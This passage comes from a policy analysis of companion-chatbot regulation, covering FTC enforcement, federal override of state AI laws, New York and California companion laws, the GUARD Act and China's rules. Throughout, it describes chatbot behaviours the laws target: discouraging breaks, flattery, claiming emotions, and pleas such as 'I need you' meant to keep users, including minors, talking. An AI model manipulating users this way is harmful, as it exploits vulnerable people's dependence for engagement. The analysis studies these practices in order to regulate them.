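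Consumer protection law also has gaps in coverage. Unfairness depends on injury to consumers, so Section 5 would probably be of little use to the call-centre staff in case A, who are workers. Enforcement priorities also change with governments, though the Amazon case shows some continuity. *Amazon to pay $2.5 Billion to settle FTC case over Prime* describes a suit that the FTC began under Lina Khan, Joe Biden's FTC chair, and settled under Donald Trump.

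In 2024 the FTC alleged that a feature of Rytr, a general AI writing assistant, let subscribers produce fake customer reviews, and its order barred the company from selling any service for generating reviews. Two of the five commissioners dissented, partly because the feature also had lawful uses. In December 2025 the agency, under new leadership, cancelled the order. The dispute was about how far a toolmaker should be responsible for what users might do, which is the central problem with general-purpose models. Section 5 did not settle that question, so the outcome depended on who ran the FTC.

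Congress extended Section 5 to unfair and deceptive practices in 1938, and the same few words have since been applied to game buttons, subscription menus, facial recognition and chatbots. States could sue OpenAI without waiting for an AI law, whereas the EU spent more than three years negotiating its AI Act. This is a substantial advantage when products change every few months. However, being able to sue does not guarantee a win. The FTC's clearest successes involve features that an investigator can reproduce by clicking through a website, and the claims that ChatGPT makes people dependent have yet to go through a trial.

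### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government may limit states' power to regulate AI. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states whose AI laws the administration considers too burdensome. The order also requested a proposal for a federal law that would override state laws, with an exception for child safety. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so these laws stand unless Congress or a court overrides them.

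Supporters of a federal override worry about the cost of complying with many different state laws. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns that a patchwork could burden companies without protecting children. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Uniform rules would be simpler to follow, but if Congress overrode state laws before agreeing on a federal standard, it would remove the authorities that have so far done the most about companion chatbots.

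General consumer laws would probably survive a federal override more easily than AI statutes, including the new state laws on AI companions. The moratorium that the House of Representatives passed in 2025 exempted general laws that treat AI like comparable technology. A similar moratorium could block a state's special duties for chatbots and still allow Arizona to argue that OpenAI had deceived its customers.

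## Laws for companion chatbots

Some governments have written laws for chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. Like a product ban, these laws single out a category of product, but most of them keep the product legal and set rules for how it must behave. An authority has to show that a chatbot belongs to the category before it can enforce any of those rules.

### The first laws in New York and California

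New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) covers systems designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship. To qualify, a system must remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Unlike New York's test, which depends on what a chatbot's maker designed it to do, California's depends on what the chatbot can do.

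| | New York, 2025 | California, SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | All users, at the start and every three hours | Users whom it could reasonably mislead, and all known minors |
| Reminder to take a break | None | Known minors, every three hours |
| Suicide and self-harm | Detect warning signs and refer users to crisis services | Prevent harmful content, refer users to crisis services and publish the protocol |
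| Sexual content | No rule | Reasonable measures to protect known minors |
| Who can sue | The attorney general | Anyone injured by a violation |
| Amount | Up to $15,000 a day | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

New York's law does not explicitly let users sue, as Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* notes. An earlier bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), would have let them sue if a violation led to self-harm or to harm by someone else.

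Neither law limits how a chatbot may persuade someone to keep talking. A fifteen-year-old who talks to a companion for two hours and fifty minutes every evening would also never see the break reminder.

### Why California's governor vetoed AB 1064

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. According to Tech Policy Press, it would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm.

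Newsom supported the bill's aim but wrote that its restrictions were so broad they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI. He argued that teenagers have to learn to use AI safely. Industry groups had asked for the veto in CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids* (2025), which objected to the bill's vague definitions and its standard for when a company should know that a user is a child. Other critics said the bill would have made companies and regulators decide which answers were factually accurate, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

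Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064, blamed the bill's defeat on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" by technology companies. Its *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) described the bill as a set of basic safety requirements that companies would have to meet before offering companions to minors. On this view, AB 1064 would have regulated chatbots rather than banned them.

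The comparison works only if a manufacturer can meet the standard. Suppose a general chatbot encourages self-harm in one conversation in a million, and children have five million conversations with it a month. Its developer can foresee that this will happen about five times a month. A court might have interpreted "foreseeably capable" more leniently, but a cautious company would probably have blocked minors from using its chatbot. Newsom's concern was therefore reasonable for general-purpose systems, whatever part lobbying played in his decision.

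His choice is unusually direct evidence about the two tools, because the same official considered both on the same day. But it is only one decision, and SB 243 was weaker than AB 1064 as well as different in form. He also didn't have to choose between them. Tech Policy Press calls the bills "dueling proposals", but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, chaired by Bauer-Kahan, later described them as complementary in *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

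### Adam's Law

Newsom had promised a new bill on children's AI safety for 2026, and on 10 September he signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Bauer-Kahan co-authored the bill. Business groups initially opposed it unless it was amended, though the California Chamber of Commerce called it an important step in the right direction in *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI supported the final law, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

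The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. Operators that admit children must take "reasonable measures" to prevent a list of behaviours, several of which concern manipulation:

- discouraging a child from taking breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to come back often
- claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion
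- encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support
- using flattery out of proportion to the context
- presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going

By default, a child can use a companion chatbot for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. The chatbot cannot send push notifications or, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over, carry memories from one conversation to the next. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also assess risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot.

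The most important difference between Adam's Law and AB 1064 is the phrase "reasonable measures". A developer whose chatbot fails once in a million conversations can still comply with Adam's Law if its precautions are good enough. The EU's 2026 ban on AI-made intimate images contains a similar defence. Newsom accepted a long list of forbidden behaviours in this form, which suggests that AB 1064's form mattered to him as well as its strictness. But the politics had also changed by then. OpenAI supported the law, and the Chamber of Commerce's letter mentions proposals for ballot initiatives that would have reduced the legislature's role.

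According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties begin on 1 July. It also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the break reminders. Since the replacements start later, California seems set to have neither version in force for the first half of 2027. The first independent audits are due by 2029, but operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue, including many companion start-ups, are exempt until 2032.

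### New York's list of unsafe features

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a second companion law on 28 October 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars operators from providing minors with any of twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature. These include features that produce emotional appeals, flattery, personal opinions or suggestions that the chatbot has human emotions, and features that use what a minor said about personal matters in an earlier session.

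Unlike Adam's Law, the New York list has no general allowance for reasonable measures. It also covers a lot of harmless conversation. If a pupil asks which of two opening sentences the chatbot prefers, the list covers an answer framed as the chatbot's own opinion. It may also cover a chatbot presenting itself as the pupil's tutor, since that could imply a professional relationship. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum as saying the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

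Hochul thus accepted the risk that a company that cannot reliably stop its model from flattering children will exclude them. A similar risk led Newsom to veto AB 1064. The title of a New York State Senate press release about the bill, *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (2026), suggests that some supporters would accept that outcome.

The law also affects adults, because an operator may provide the listed features only after using an approved method to establish that a user is not a minor. An adult who declines the age check gets the same version as a minor. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that operators must offer several methods, including at least one that doesn't rely on government identification.

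### Keeping minors away from companions

The GUARD Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress by Senator Josh Hawley, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to tell users of all ages that they are not human and have no professional credentials. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2026). It does not appear to have become law by early December.

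A ban for minors is simpler than a list of twelve or fourteen behaviours. A parent can understand it at once, and nobody has to decide when praise becomes flattery. But much more depends on how the law defines a companion chatbot. If the definition covers a homework assistant by mistake, a conduct rule may require the company to add a notice and a crisis protocol, while a ban would take the assistant away from pupils. Civil liberties groups have criticised the bill's language as overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors*. A ban for minors also does nothing for an adult who has become dependent on a chatbot.

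China regulates services for adults and children in one set of rules. Its internet regulator and four other government bodies issued interim measures on human-like AI interaction on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins list emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users among the risks that led to the rules. Services may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, provoke extreme emotional reactions or promote unhealthy habits, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026).

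China's limits concern how content may affect a child, whereas New York's list mostly describes the chatbot's output. A Chinese official therefore has to judge what counts as an extreme reaction.

The Chinese rules raise the same problem of definition as the American ones. After the draft appeared in late 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) asked whether it would apply only to companions or to virtually all chatbots. Xinhua describes the final measures as covering systems that simulate human personality and communication in "continuous emotional interactions". That description might exclude an assistant that consoles a user once but could include one that a user confides in every night.

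### When a general assistant becomes a companion

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can draft a spreadsheet formula and then discuss the user's divorce. Whether they count as companion chatbots under a statute depends on its wording.

New York's 2025 law probably gives their developers the best argument that they aren't covered. All three can hold personal conversations, but an authority would also have to show that the company designed the product to simulate a relationship and that the product asks unprompted emotional questions. The law excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. This exclusion has the same weakness as the AI Act's reliance on intended purpose, since a company writes its own marketing. A developer that advertises its assistant as a friend would weaken its case for exclusion.

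In California, all three probably count as companions if they can remember users and sustain a relationship. SB 243 excludes bots used only for customer service, productivity and similar purposes, but people also use general assistants for other things. Bass, Berry & Sims point out that a chatbot's purpose does not decide its category unless an exemption applies. Eichen and Leong likewise expect Adam's Law to cover some general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI's support for a law named after a ChatGPT user suggests that the company expects to be covered.

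New York's 2026 law covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language, whether or not it resembles a companion. Colorado's 2026 law is about as broad. Eichen and Leong say it requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. Whether a chatbot counts as a companion has mattered less as the laws have become stricter.

The exclusions matter more for specialised products. California's definition excludes a video game character that can discuss only the game, but the character loses that exclusion if it can also talk about the player's depression. It also excludes a smart speaker that neither sustains a relationship nor tends to provoke emotional responses. Adam's Law also excludes chatbots that employers offer only to their staff.

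California's SB 243 excludes a bot that is "used only for" customer service, but the exclusion is hard to apply because it does not say whose use counts. Suppose an airline provides a chatbot only for bookings, but a lonely man tells it about his day for company, and it answers warmly. If the customer's use counts, he alone could make the software a companion chatbot under the law. A court may prefer to look at the airline's use, because otherwise a company could not know in advance which law applied to it. But Crowell & Moring warned before Newsom signed the bill that its definition could cover website chatbots and virtual assistants.

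New York's newer exclusion for customer service is easier to apply because it requires that the chatbot be *unable* to respond on other topics. An inspector can test this by typing "I'm lonely tonight." The airline's chatbot passes if it offers only to change a flight, regardless of how a particular customer feels about it. The shopping assistant in case C would fail this test if it discussed the shopper's family troubles.

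### Case B under the companion laws

None of these American state laws forbids the chatbot's bedtime plea in case B if the user is an adult who has proved his age. New York's 2025 law, if it applies, requires a reminder that he is talking to software, which he already knows. SB 243 requires a crisis protocol, but he has not mentioned suicide.

If the user is fifteen, the newer laws protect him much better. From July 2027, an operator in California must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from discouraging breaks, and "I need you" also comes close to a claim of emotion. If he has already talked for an hour, the default time limit should have ended the session. In New York, the plea is an emotional appeal, so a feature that produces it will be unlawful from January. Public authorities in both states can enforce these laws without proving that the plea changed his decision or harmed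 him. Those two requirements are the main obstacles to applying the AI Act's ban on manipulation. But if he sues in California himself over emotional harm, he must show serious emotional distress.

A law's wording can affect whether it still applies when a chatbot changes tactics. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, the tactic that kept people chatting longest played on their curiosity, so it may not count as an emotional appeal under New York's law. California's rule against discouraging breaks fits this tactic better because it describes the result rather than the method. New York's attorney general can add features to the state's list by regulation, but only if they simulate a relationship or are deceptive as to minors.

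The penalties also vary widely. New York's 2025 maximum of $15,000 a day comes to about $5.5 million a year, which a large developer could easily afford. Under Adam's Law, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a company's negligence let pleas reach 100,000 children, the maximum would be $500 million. New York's second law allows $25,000 per violation but leaves unclear whether each message is a separate violation.

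### Early evidence of effect

There is little evidence on whether these laws change chatbots, partly because the strictest duties have not yet taken effect. New York's first law is thirteen months old and SB 243 is eleven months old. When the New York law took effect in 2025, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, promised to enforce it against unsafe products (WSHU, 2025), but her promise is not evidence of enforcement. The best-known state lawsuits over chatbots, including those against OpenAI, rely largely on general consumer law.

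Character.AI ended open-ended conversations with under-18s before SB 243 took effect. The coming law was at most one of several pressures on the company, so the withdrawal is poor evidence of what the law achieved. SB 243 also requires operators to publish protocols, which can show what a company has promised to do but not how often its chatbot follows them.

Better data should arrive after July 2027, when operators must begin reporting each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These figures will be hard to interpret. If a company's referrals rise from 10,000 to 15,000, its detection may have improved, it may have gained users, or more of them may be in distress. The reports will not include manipulative goodbyes, but researchers could measure those by repeating the audit of companion apps before and after January 2027, using test accounts for adults and for minors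 in New York and in a state without such a law.
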